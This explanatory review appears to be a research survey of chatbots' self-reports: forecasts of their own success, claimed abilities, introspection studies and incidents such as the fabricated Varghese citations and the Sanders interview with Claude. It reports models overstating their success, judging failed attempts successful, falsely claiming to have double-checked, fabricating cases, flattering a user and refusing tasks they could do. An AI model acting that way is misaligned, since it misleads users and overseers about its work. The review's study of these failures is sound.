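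Admitting a mistake can also make a chatbot more credible. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more expert and more trustworthy when it corrected its own error than when a web page or a human expert corrected it. One participant reported losing no trust, because the later replies had corrected the misinformation. A chatbot that corrects itself does deserve more credit than one that leaves its mistakes for others to find. But all of these chatbots had made an error, and one self-correction is little evidence of how many other errors go uncorrected.

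A model can persuade people without claiming to be competent. In further experiments by Jones and colleagues, students gave in to the assistant much more often after a conversation with it than when they saw only a hint that it thought the answer was A. They also went along with a model more often than with a person who argued in the same way (83% against 65%). Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Much of what looks like faith in a machine's competence may therefore be a response to fluent argument, much as readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment responded to length.

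*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) varied whether an AI system disclosed its advanced abilities, and reports that the effect on trust depended on the user's expertise. The design is nearly right for comparing newcomers with experts, but the users appear to have been simulated personas, so the result is only a prediction of how people would behave.

### Do novices believe more?

Studies that compare people by their knowledge of AI mostly measure trust in general, and their results conflict. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), university students who knew little about how language models work trusted ChatGPT more than those with technical knowledge. Familiarity alone didn't predict trust. Novices said in interviews that they had accepted its fluent answers at first and grown more critical with experience. But *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) found that self-described AI novices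 trusted a model less than self-described experts did. These self-ratings probably reflect confidence as well as knowledge, which may explain the conflicting results.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, measured 500 US adults' knowledge of language models, using only two questions, and separately measured how often they used AI. Among the 116 people who saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes, those who knew least about language models trusted them most for health information. They were also the most confident that they could decide when to rely on one. Detailed warnings about risks lowered trust, particularly among people with low knowledge scores. How often people used AI did not reliably change the effect of the warnings.

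That last result is the closest thing to a test of light users, but it isn't very close. The researchers wrote the warnings, so participants weren't judging a model's account of itself. Most participants were also regular users, and few had barely tried a chatbot. One participant who found the examples of bad answers unrealistic suggested that paying $20 a month for ChatGPT might explain the difference. A heavy user could have this kind of reason for dismissing a warning that a newcomer would accept.

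None of these experiments compared how much light and heavy users believe what a model says about its own reliability. No experiment has therefore directly supported or refuted the claim that people who rarely use AI are especially ready to believe a chatbot about itself. Records of real conversations can't easily settle the question, because they show what users typed next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. The experiments show that readers in general follow a model's tone, often even when the tone is uninformative. If heavy users do so just as much, light users are not unusually credulous.

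## Tests of whether models can predict their own success

Someone deciding whether to give a chatbot a task needs the chatbot's forecast before it starts, but most research on models' confidence concerns answers they have already written. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared models' forecasts of their own success at programming with their actual results, using OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models.

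### Forecasts before the work starts

The simplest of Barkan and colleagues' three experiments used 1,140 short Python exercises. They showed a model each exercise, told it not to write a solution yet, and asked for the percentage chance that it would succeed in one attempt. The instructions warned that a later failure would have very serious consequences. The model then tried the exercise in a separate conversation. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning for this test because a model that reasons before replying could solve the exercise first and report the result as a forecast.

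Every model predicted that it would solve more exercises than it did. Most models still tended to give higher forecasts for the exercises they went on to solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing these exercises from the ones they failed. The Claude family was an exception, as its more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction. But most Claude models were still worse at it than several GPT and Llama models.

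People might do no better than the models. Barkan and colleagues had no human forecasts for these exercises, but they cite work by Cash and colleagues in which models predicted their own trivia scores about as accurately as people did, or more so.

### Jobs that cost money to get wrong

In the second experiment, each model played a contractor and was offered nine programming jobs, one at a time. It earned $1 for correct code, lost $1 for incorrect code and could decline any job. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepted every job or declined every job would therefore break even on average, while one that perfectly predicted its own success would make 50 cents per offer. Earlier jobs and their outcomes stayed in the conversation, and the researchers told the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

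GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began by accepting far too many jobs but was down to about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make money. Claude Opus 4, a more capable model than most of the Sonnets, did worse than all of them. After failing at about half of the jobs in their records, all the models still predicted, on average, that they had a better than 50% chance of success.

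The models that improved did so mainly by declining more jobs, since they became only slightly better at telling the jobs they would complete from those they would fail. Declining more jobs helped only because even models with a modest ability to do this tended to forecast lower chances of success on the jobs they would fail, so they declined those first.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their forecasts. For each model, they looked for a forecast cut-off above which it accepted jobs and below which it declined them. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of the models' choices. The models were somewhat risk-averse, as people usually are. Their decisions were reasonable given their forecasts, but lost money because the forecasts were too high.

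Suppose that a model gains $1 for each job it completes and loses $1 for each it fails. It accepts any job it rates at 80% or more, and it forecasts 85% for jobs it completes half the time. Its forecasts imply an average gain of 70 cents per job, but the actual average is zero. If a few failures lower its forecasts by 10 points, to 75%, it will decline all of these jobs, although its forecasts are still 25 points too high. A modest fall in overconfidence could therefore produce a large fall in the number of jobs accepted.

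A chatbot's willingness to start a task is therefore not independent evidence that it can finish. If the willingness follows from its own prediction that it will succeed, a wrong prediction makes the willingness misleading too.

### Confidence during long tasks

In the third experiment, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 real software bugs. They could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, on each bug, and after every call they estimated their chance of fixing it.

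Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident as it worked, though Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on bugs they went on to fix, which at first helped to separate successes from failures, but it later rose more slowly on the bugs they failed to fix. Only four models, all from OpenAI, told successes from failures reliably better after submitting their work than at the first step. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than those that didn't.

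In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder programming tasks. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, first from the task and the existing code, and later from the finished work. In another version, the researchers told the copy to look for bugs in the finished work before giving its estimate.

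Each cell in the last three columns gives overconfidence, followed by discrimination (guessing scores 50%).

| Model | Tasks completed | Before the work | After the work | After a hunt for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 points, 62% | 39 points, 58% | 26 points, 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 points, 53% | 55 points, 51% | 40 points, 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 points, 64% | 34 points, 55% | 20 points, 64% |

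Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so it predicted success on almost every task. The overconfidence figures are large enough to trust, but 100 tasks are too few to measure discrimination well. For example, Claude's discrimination score of 64% before the work could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 78%.

Looking for bugs made all three models less overconfident. But it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates equally for good and bad work, so a user could have got the same benefit by subtracting 12 points from every estimate.

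Asking another chatbot would not have helped much either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell during the work, the opposite of the other team's result. Claude's average estimate went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, 10 points below its actual success rate. Their experiment used different models and harder tasks, and the copy judged a record of the work instead of doing it. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. The drop did little to identify failures, because confidence fell nearly as much on failures as on successes. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), which includes long web-research tasks, early confidence was also a weak guide to failure, and substantial overconfidence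 remained at the end. A user who asks an agent partway through whether it will succeed may get a more pessimistic answer than before without learning whether to stop it.

### What it costs to believe a forecast

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared three models on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to set up systems, repair software or process data. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest models with downloadable weights. Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work, are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model forecast its chance of success from the task description alone. The researchers measured each model's actual success rate by running it 32 times on every task.

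On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

To see how much time these gaps could waste, suppose a user hands over 100 tasks like those in TBLite. Each success saves half an hour, and each failure wastes an hour on finding the problem and undoing the damage. With these invented figures, handing over tasks saves time overall only if the model succeeds at more than two-thirds of them. The forecasts below add each gap to the model's success rate.

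| Model | Forecast | Actual success | Time the user expects to save | Time the user saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 29 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 15.5 hours | −17.5 hours |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 20 hours | −37 hours |

A user who relied on Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own success would expect to save 20 hours but would lose 37. GLM-5.2 is also overconfident, but it succeeds often enough that relying on its predictions still saves time. A user who chose between the small models based on their predictions would pick the worse one.

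Errors on some individual tasks were much larger than the averages. Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success on one task from the harder set and failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 also forecast 88% for that task and succeeded 26 times. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast only 18%, which was reasonable given that it succeeded once in 32 attempts. But when it reviewed those attempts afterwards, it judged 31 of them successful. A model can therefore forecast a low chance of success and still wrongly report afterwards that it succeeded.

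These models were not the strongest of late 2026, and the strongest may forecast better. The difference between GLM-5.2 and the small models and the trend among Claude models give some reason to hope so. But the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were among the best available at the time, and they were 35 to 77 points overconfident before starting work.

### Asking a model how good it is at something

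People often ask about a kind of work rather than a single task. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) came closer to that situation by describing a task to a model and asking it to rate its skill. The tasks came from 31 datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and transport. In one, the model had to predict whether a person had diabetes from their other survey answers. The researchers asked for the rating in three forms: a predicted score on the task, a whole number from 1 to 5, and a decimal between 0 and 1.

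The three smaller models' ratings had little or no relation to how well they did. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat related to its results, but the spread of its predictions was a better guide. When it gave nearly the same probability to every person in the data, it usually predicted badly. This spread, which can be calculated without knowing the right answers, accounted for about 60% of the variation in its scores across the 31 tasks.

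Models may also have little general skill to report. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o mini predict several different facts from each dataset and found that only 19% of the variation in its scores was between datasets, while most was between questions about the same data. Even a model that accurately remembered all its past results could claim to be good with medical records and be right about one question but wrong about the next.

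A model's answer can also depend on how the user words the question. In *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), researchers asked models whether they could do various tasks, then changed the tasks slightly and asked again. Every model changed its judgement in more than 45% of cases. The paper attributes this to models treating their memory of a solution as a sign that they can reason their way to one.

None of these models had been specially trained to judge their own abilities, but such training can work. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had models choose between solving a problem themselves and passing it to a stronger system. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model when its choice matched its record on five earlier attempts at the problem. On mathematics, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, improved from 0.53 to 0.80 on a scale where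 1 means every choice is right, and it kept 99% of its ability to solve problems. When they instead trained it to copy the correct choices, it kept only about a tenth of that ability.

Sometimes an instruction is enough to make a model more willing to decline a task. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested models on a number puzzle of adjustable difficulty and found that models of every size attempted puzzles beyond their ability. Two of the larger ones, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, declined more readily once the instructions encouraged them to admit ignorance. The same "I can do that" may therefore deserve more trust from one product than from another, but users can't easily tell whether a company has trained or instructed its chatbot to admit ignorance.

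### When models claim too little

Models seem to underestimate their chance of success much less often than they overestimate it. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, 62% of estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%. The clearest cases in the research of models underrating themselves concern other things, such as how fast they work.

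In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. They often predicted minutes for work that took seconds. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically guessed slightly too low, and their guesses were not reliably related to the actual times.

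Garikaparthi's explanation is that training text shows how long such work takes people but not how fast the model runs, which depends on the hardware, the network and the tools it uses. GPT-5's errors are consistent with this explanation. When the task that looked harder was actually the quicker of the pair, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only 2 of 11 cases.

Users of coding agents have noticed the same thing. The blog post *coding agents sense of time* cites a case from August 2026 in which Claude estimated three to four weeks for a chatbot feature that took one day. This is an anecdote, and the estimate might have been about right for a human team. But someone who believed it could abandon a project that an agent would finish in a day. Models can also underestimate time. After some longer tasks with tools, GPT-4o reported that ten minutes of work had taken 30 seconds.

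Models also sometimes predict that they will refuse a request that they then carry out. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own refusals with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, 93.0%. On borderline requests, most errors were predicted refusals that did not happen. Llama 405B, an older Meta model, predicted refusal so often that its predictions were a poor guide to its behavior.

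Apart from that bias, models predict their refusals far better than their successes. One likely reason is that a refusal depends mostly on the wording of the request, which the model can already see, while an obstacle in a programming task may appear only after the model starts work.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes a test in which models seemed to understate their knowledge more generally. Researchers asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, and nearly all of them wrote factual questions to which they clearly knew the answers. Taken literally, these models were claiming not to know things they knew. But the request may have been close to impossible, because a model that has to supply the correct answer can hardly write a question it can't answer. None of the models pointed this out, which may have been their real failing.

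*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that declined to analyse topics sensitive for its provider but readily did the same kind of analysis on other topics. The paper argues that a lack of information can't fully explain the refusals. Legal caution might explain them, which would mean the model was unwilling rather than unable. A user who reads "I can't" has no way to tell which is the case.

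Training text about older systems could also bias models against AI in general. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) had eight models rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks. In mid-2024, every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. Describing the algorithm as a language-model agent lowered its ratings further. Yet when the researchers showed the models ten predictions from each and asked them to bet on one, most models favoured the algorithm, often even when the human had the better record.

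Bo and colleagues repeated the ratings in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5. The average gap had almost disappeared, and these models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the earlier ones had. If old text did lead models to rate machines lower, newer text or newer training has largely reversed this. The ratings are not self-reports, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models expect more of themselves than of AI agents in general. None of these experiments measured how often a chatbot in everyday use denies an ability it has.

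### The dispute over introspection

A model could predict its own behaviour by drawing on something inside itself, or by reasoning about what a system like it would probably do. An outsider can reason the same way, so only the first would give the model what philosophers call privileged access. People have this kind of access to their hunger, which they can feel without watching how much they eat.

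*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the best-known evidence that models have some self-knowledge, which comes from Binder and colleagues. They trained one model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. This suggests that it used information about itself that the records lacked, unless the second model was worse at learning from them. Later work by Li and colleagues, cited in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), found that models need less training to explain themselves than to explain another model.

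Song and colleagues looked for the same advantage in language, where models should be able to report on themselves accurately. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. After the researchers accounted for how similar the models were, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than other models' replies did. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) points out that some of these models were smaller, so larger ones might do better.

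In a second study, Song and colleagues reconsidered an earlier claim that models can report their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request usually reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same request and sentence could guess the temperature just as accurately. The first model was therefore judging its text as any reader might, rather than introspecting.

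Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic, first published in 2025, avoid that problem by changing the model's internal state directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity while it processed an unrelated question. When asked whether it noticed anything unusual, the model sometimes named the concept. An outsider could not have learned from the conversation that the pattern was there.

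Adding a concept also makes a model more likely to mention it, so the model might name it correctly without noticing the added pattern. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the paper on these experiments, therefore counts a success only if the model reports something unusual before naming the concept. This rule is sensible, but the model passed in only some trials, so the ability isn't dependable.

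Researchers disagree partly about what counts as introspection. The Anthropic paper accepts Song and colleagues' definition, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same effort. It would call Binder and colleagues' finding "self-modeling", because their model predicted its behaviour and didn't report on a state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also requires the model to represent the state as its own. Everything a model does depends on its internal states, so a correct answer can rely on a state without the model representing it that way.

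Newer results leave the question open. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tests whether models can predict their own arbitrary preferences, which general knowledge shouldn't reveal, and reports evidence of how that ability arises inside the model. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, cites work in which researchers solved standard tests of this kind without access to the model's internals. The review concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

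Detecting an added concept is also very different from predicting whether one can repair a program. In the most relevant comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which mathematics problems Qwen3-1.7B could solve. The probe scored 0.70, while the untrained model's own choices scored 0.53. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about its chances of success that its answers didn't convey, much as Steyvers and colleagues found for confidence in finished answers. Some of that information may be how hard each problem looks, which an outsider could judge from the question.

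## A professor, a lawyer, a senator and newsrooms that took a chatbot's word

No experiment has compared how readily light and heavy users believe what a chatbot says about itself, but in several public incidents people seem to have believed a chatbot and got into trouble for it. In two of the best known, a teacher and a lawyer each relied on what ChatGPT said about its own work. In two others, a senator and several newsrooms treated a chatbot's statements about technology companies as evidence.

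Incidents like these get reported because something went wrong. If a teacher asks ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay, doubts the answer and drops the matter, nobody reports it. The cases show what can happen when someone relies on a chatbot's account, but not how often that happens or whether newcomers rely on such accounts more than others do.

### "Did you write this?"

In May 2023, Jared Mumm, who taught agriculture at Texas A&M University-Commerce, emailed a class of seniors who had celebrated their graduation the weekend before. Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students* (2023) reports that he had pasted their last three essays into ChatGPT to find out whether it had written them, and it replied that it had written every one. He had tested each paper twice. The Washington Post reported that everyone in the class would get an X, meaning "incomplete", and that the students ChatGPT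 had implicated received a zero.

ChatGPT could not have known the answer to Mumm's question, because it had neither a record of other people's conversations nor a reliable way to recognise its own writing. But people can usually say whether they wrote something, so the question seems reasonable to anyone who expects a chatbot to work like a person. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants similarly expected AI to find hard what people find hard.

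A Reddit user tested the method on Mumm's own writing. ChatGPT said that a passage from his doctoral dissertation on pig farming had several features of AI writing and that a language model could have generated it. When the user pasted in Mumm's email to the class, ChatGPT replied, "Yes, I wrote the content you've shared." It also said, correctly, that it would have no record if someone had used it to help draft an email, which undermined its claim of authorship.

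Mumm could have run a similar check before he emailed anyone, using essays written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Testing each paper twice was no substitute, because a program that identifies every text as its own will do so again. Suppose 6 of the 30 students in a class used ChatGPT. If the program identifies all 30 essays as its own, 24 of the accusations are false, and its answers don't show which ones.

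Even software built to detect AI text would have been risky to rely on. OpenAI had released such a tool that January and warned that it mislabelled text 9% of the time. If that rate applied to human writing, the tool would wrongly flag about 2 of the 24 honest students on a single essay. If each student submitted three essays and the errors were independent, it would flag about 6 of them at least once.

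Some students had better evidence because they had written their essays in Google Docs, which records the time of each change. Rolling Stone reports that Mumm at first ignored this evidence, according to the students, and commented in the grading system that he didn't grade "AI bullshit". The Reddit user who had publicised the email, and who was engaged to one of the accused students, said Mumm later apologised to at least one other. KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) reports, citing the same person, that Mumm reversed his position.

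Texas A&M University-Commerce stated that nobody had failed the class or been unable to graduate because of the episode. It had cleared several students, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. The Post reported that their diplomas were on hold until they finished it. One student admitted to using ChatGPT in the course, so the chatbot may have been right about one of the essays, but only because it accused everybody.

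The only evidence that Mumm was inexperienced with chatbots is that he misspelled the program's name as "Chat GTP" in his email and that the Reddit user, who was on the other side of the dispute, guessed he had little familiarity with them. He didn't answer either publication's request for comment. The clearest case of a person without experience is one of the students he accused, whose fiancé said she had never heard of ChatGPT.

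If Mumm was a newcomer, he fits only half of the common claim. He believed what the chatbot told him about its past actions, but he overrated it, crediting it with an ability that it lacked and that specialist software only partly had.

### "Is Varghese a real case?"

The case of Steven Schwartz is much better documented, because a federal judge questioned him under oath. Schwartz had practised law in New York for about 30 years, mostly handling injury and workers' compensation claims in state courts. He represented Roberto Mata, who said a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight in August 2019. The airline asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had filed it in February 2022, after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, an international treaty. Schwartz wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

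Schwartz, a lawyer, tried ChatGPT because his firm's research service wouldn't let him search federal cases. He said in his sworn *Affidavit* (Schwartz, 2023) that he had never used it for legal research before and didn't know that its content could be false. His own lawyers wrote in *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023) that he had used it once or twice before, for leisure, when his children were showing him the program.

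Schwartz was therefore a light user by almost any definition, and he greatly overrated ChatGPT. He told the court that he had thought it was "a super search engine". According to a New York Times report reproduced by Washington Courts, he also believed it had greater reach than standard legal databases. He got this opinion from his children and from enthusiastic articles about AI, not from anything ChatGPT had said about itself.

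Schwartz's questions left little room for an answer he didn't want. He first told ChatGPT to "argue that" the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. ChatGPT noted that the answer depended on the law of the country where the lawsuit was filed, then said that bankruptcy did pause it. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. Judge Castel wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that the chatbot "complied by making them up". At the hearing, according to Inner City Press (2023), Castel asked Schwartz whether he had asked ChatGPT what the law was or only for a case to support him.

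ChatGPT's replies implied that it could search court records. When Schwartz asked to see the opinion in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, it answered "Certainly!" and supplied what it called a brief excerpt, which amounted to claiming that it had found the opinion. In a second sworn statement, published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, Schwartz said he thought the program was showing him only the relevant passages.

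There was no such case. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca filed the argument on 1 March 2023, and two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases it cited. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for six of them and handed in the partial opinions it wrote. On 4 May, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why the court shouldn't punish him.

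At some point in this sequence, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT apologised for the confusion and replied that, "upon double-checking", it had found that the case did exist and was available on the databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, points out that ChatGPT had not double-checked anything and could not have. In his view, people asked whether they are sure often say they have checked, so a system trained on human dialogue will tend to say the same.

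Whether the lawyer Schwartz believed ChatGPT's claim that its cases were real, as many people understand the story, depends on when he asked, and the screenshots he gave the court have no dates. In his May affidavit, he said that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggests that the assurance came before he relied on the cases. In his June statement, he said he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already strongly suspected that *Varghese* was invented. On that account, the false reply confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT answered without regard for the truth. Yet the brief his lawyers filed two days later again mentioned the assurance while arguing that he'd had no idea the cases were fake.

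Castel called these explanations "shifting and contradictory" and treated them as evidence of bad faith. The May version would support the common claim about light users, because it makes the lawyer a good example of misplaced trust. If the June version is true, he is a counterexample: a man with almost no experience of chatbots who asked one to confirm its own output and disbelieved it, because a judge and the opposing lawyers had told him otherwise.

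Schwartz did rely on the implied claim that the excerpts came from real opinions, but it is also unclear how long he believed it. He testified that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it, and that it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could have made it up. Castel accepted that Schwartz had searched for the case, but not that the possibility of fabrication had never occurred to him. By the time Schwartz submitted the copies in April, he had read Avianca's brief, understood that the court couldn't find the cases and failed to find one himself. Castel concluded that he had deliberately avoided confirming that the cases were fake, though he had good reason to suspect it.

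Schwartz also had a motive to exaggerate his ignorance, because Castel could punish him only for acting in bad faith. At one point he claimed not to know the meaning of "F.3d", an abbreviation every American litigator sees for a series of federal court reports, and Castel didn't believe him.

Schwartz could have checked in minutes, since he knew of free websites that display a decision when someone types in its citation. The docket number and page reference given for *Varghese* each belonged to another case. The text was also a warning sign, since it begins with a woman suing over a man's death and then turns to a different man who missed a flight because of overbooking.

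In late May, Willison tried another kind of check and asked ChatGPT for a summary of *Varghese*. Sometimes it wrote a realistic fake, and sometimes it said it couldn't find any information about the case. The chat history that Schwartz later filed shows that ChatGPT supplied the long excerpts on request, though Willison had suspected in May that the lawyers forced them out of it to cover up an honest mistake. The model may have changed between March and May, but the varying answers suggest that repeating the question in fresh conversations could have exposed the problem.

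Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He stressed that lawyers may use reliable AI tools, and that the case would have looked quite different if these two had admitted the error in March.

LoDuca signed the March filing without reading any of the cases it cited, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. He had far better grounds for that trust than Schwartz had for trusting ChatGPT, but he made the same mistake of accepting a source's word for something he could have looked up.

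### The senator's witness

A chatbot's statements about companies raise a different problem, because the person asking can't check them by testing the chatbot. On 19 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont released a nine-minute video in which he questions Claude about AI and privacy. He sits at a long conference table, facing a smartphone on a microphone stand where a human guest would be (Carvão, 2026). In the caption to *I spoke to AI agent Claude*, Sanders (2026) calls what the AI says about the dangers of AI "shocking". The video had more than two million views when Mike Masnick criticised it in Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets*.

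Sanders first asked how much of the information AI collects is used by companies, and what would surprise Americans about how they collect it. Claude took up the suggestion of surprise and described a practice that "would probably shock most Americans", in which companies gather people's browsing history, location and purchases and feed them into AI systems that build detailed profiles. Sanders later asked how people could trust AI companies with their privacy when those companies use personal information to make money. His question already pointed to a contradiction, and The Mary Sue (2026) reports that Claude agreed there was one.

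The best-known exchange is about a moratorium on new data centres. Claude at first said there were real trade-offs and that strict rules on data might work better. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent such rules. Claude replied that he was absolutely right, that it had been "naive about the political reality" and that a moratorium made sense.

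Masnick sees this as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. But Sanders had given a reason that might also change a person's mind. In an informal replay, Cora7, a blog whose post on the video was drafted by Claude, gave two of Anthropic's 2025 models the transcript up to Sanders's objection and let each reply three times. All six replies moved towards a moratorium, and none used the word "naive". This suggests that the change of position wasn't a fluke, but it doesn't show whether the models were persuaded or just deferring, because every run contained the same argument. To test that, someone would have to push back without giving a reason, or argue just as well for the other side.

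The day after the video, Will Manidis posted a test on X of whether Claude's answers depended on who was asking. He put the privacy question to Claude under two names. Gizmodo reports that Claude told "Senator Sanders" that it was collecting data on a huge scale, and told "the President", Donald Trump, that this was mostly harmless and that the real issue was Clearview, a facial recognition company. The two answers can't both be a fair summary of Anthropic's conduct. One pair of answers is slight evidence about the effect of a name, since replies vary from run to run. But the result is awkward for Anthropic, which in November 2025 had described its efforts to train Claude to be politically even-handed, according to Fortune (2025).

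Sanders's defenders reply that much of what Claude said was true. Companies do track what people browse and buy to make money. Gizmodo found none of this groundbreaking but thought the senator had a point. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was more generous, writing in *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* that "Claude is actually pretty good on the issues."

The defence is partly fair. A leading question can produce a correct answer, and critics are wrong to dismiss everything Claude said because of how Sanders asked. Masnick objects more specifically that Claude's description fits data brokers and advertising companies, whereas Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and from charging for access to its models. He agrees that AI companies' growing profiles of their chatbot users are a real concern. Viewers had good reason to come away worried about data collection,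 but not to conclude that Anthropic had been caught doing something wrong.

Either way, the facts are credible because journalists and researchers have documented them, and Claude being an AI doesn't make them more so. The model has no access to its maker's servers or accounts. Gizmodo suggested that members of Congress might one day confront Anthropic's chief executive with the model's answers. They could fairly ask why his product gives different answers to different people, but they would need other evidence of what the company does with data.

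Sanders is hard to use as a test of credulity. He had already interviewed several AI researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo, and none of the coverage establishes how often he used chatbots. He also favoured a moratorium on data centres, and Claude ended up agreeing with him, so the recording could be useful to him whether or not he believed Claude. The video encouraged its viewers, rather than Sanders, to take a chatbot's word.

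### An apology to order

In early January 2026, Reuters, Newsweek, CNBC and other outlets ran headlines saying that Grok had apologised for producing sexualised images of minors, or that it was fixing its safeguards. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. The reports relied on a post in which Grok expressed deep regret for an image it had made on 28 December, called it "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

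Most of the coverage left out the request that produced Grok's apology. According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*, an X user had told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Another user then asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote one telling people who couldn't handle innovation to log off. Others had it rewrite the apology in the voice of a *Star Wars* character. Editors had no more reason to treat the apology as xAI's position than the non-apology.

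Reporters could check the apology's claim that Grok had published the image, because Grok's posts were public. But the apology was no evidence for its claim that xAI was reviewing its safeguards, which depended on what people at the company were doing. Techdirt saw no sign that xAI was changing anything or thought anything had failed. Wired reporters looked at what Grok was still posting and counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed in under five minutes.

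The false reassurance was itself harmful because it could lead readers to think the company had accepted responsibility and was dealing with the problem. Reuters later changed its headline and added reporting, but most of the other stories were still online when Techdirt wrote about them. Nobody recorded how much the journalists used AI. Reporters and editors at large news organisations in 2026 were probably familiar with chatbots, so this incident is poor evidence that inexperience was to blame.

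### How the question gets into the answer

A language model continues the conversation it is given, so it can build its answer on whatever the question assumes. Training on raters' preferences can also reward agreement, much as it may reward a confident tone. The Grok note has a simpler explanation, which is that the model followed a user's instruction, as it would a request for a poem. Newsrooms erred by reporting the note without the instruction that produced it.

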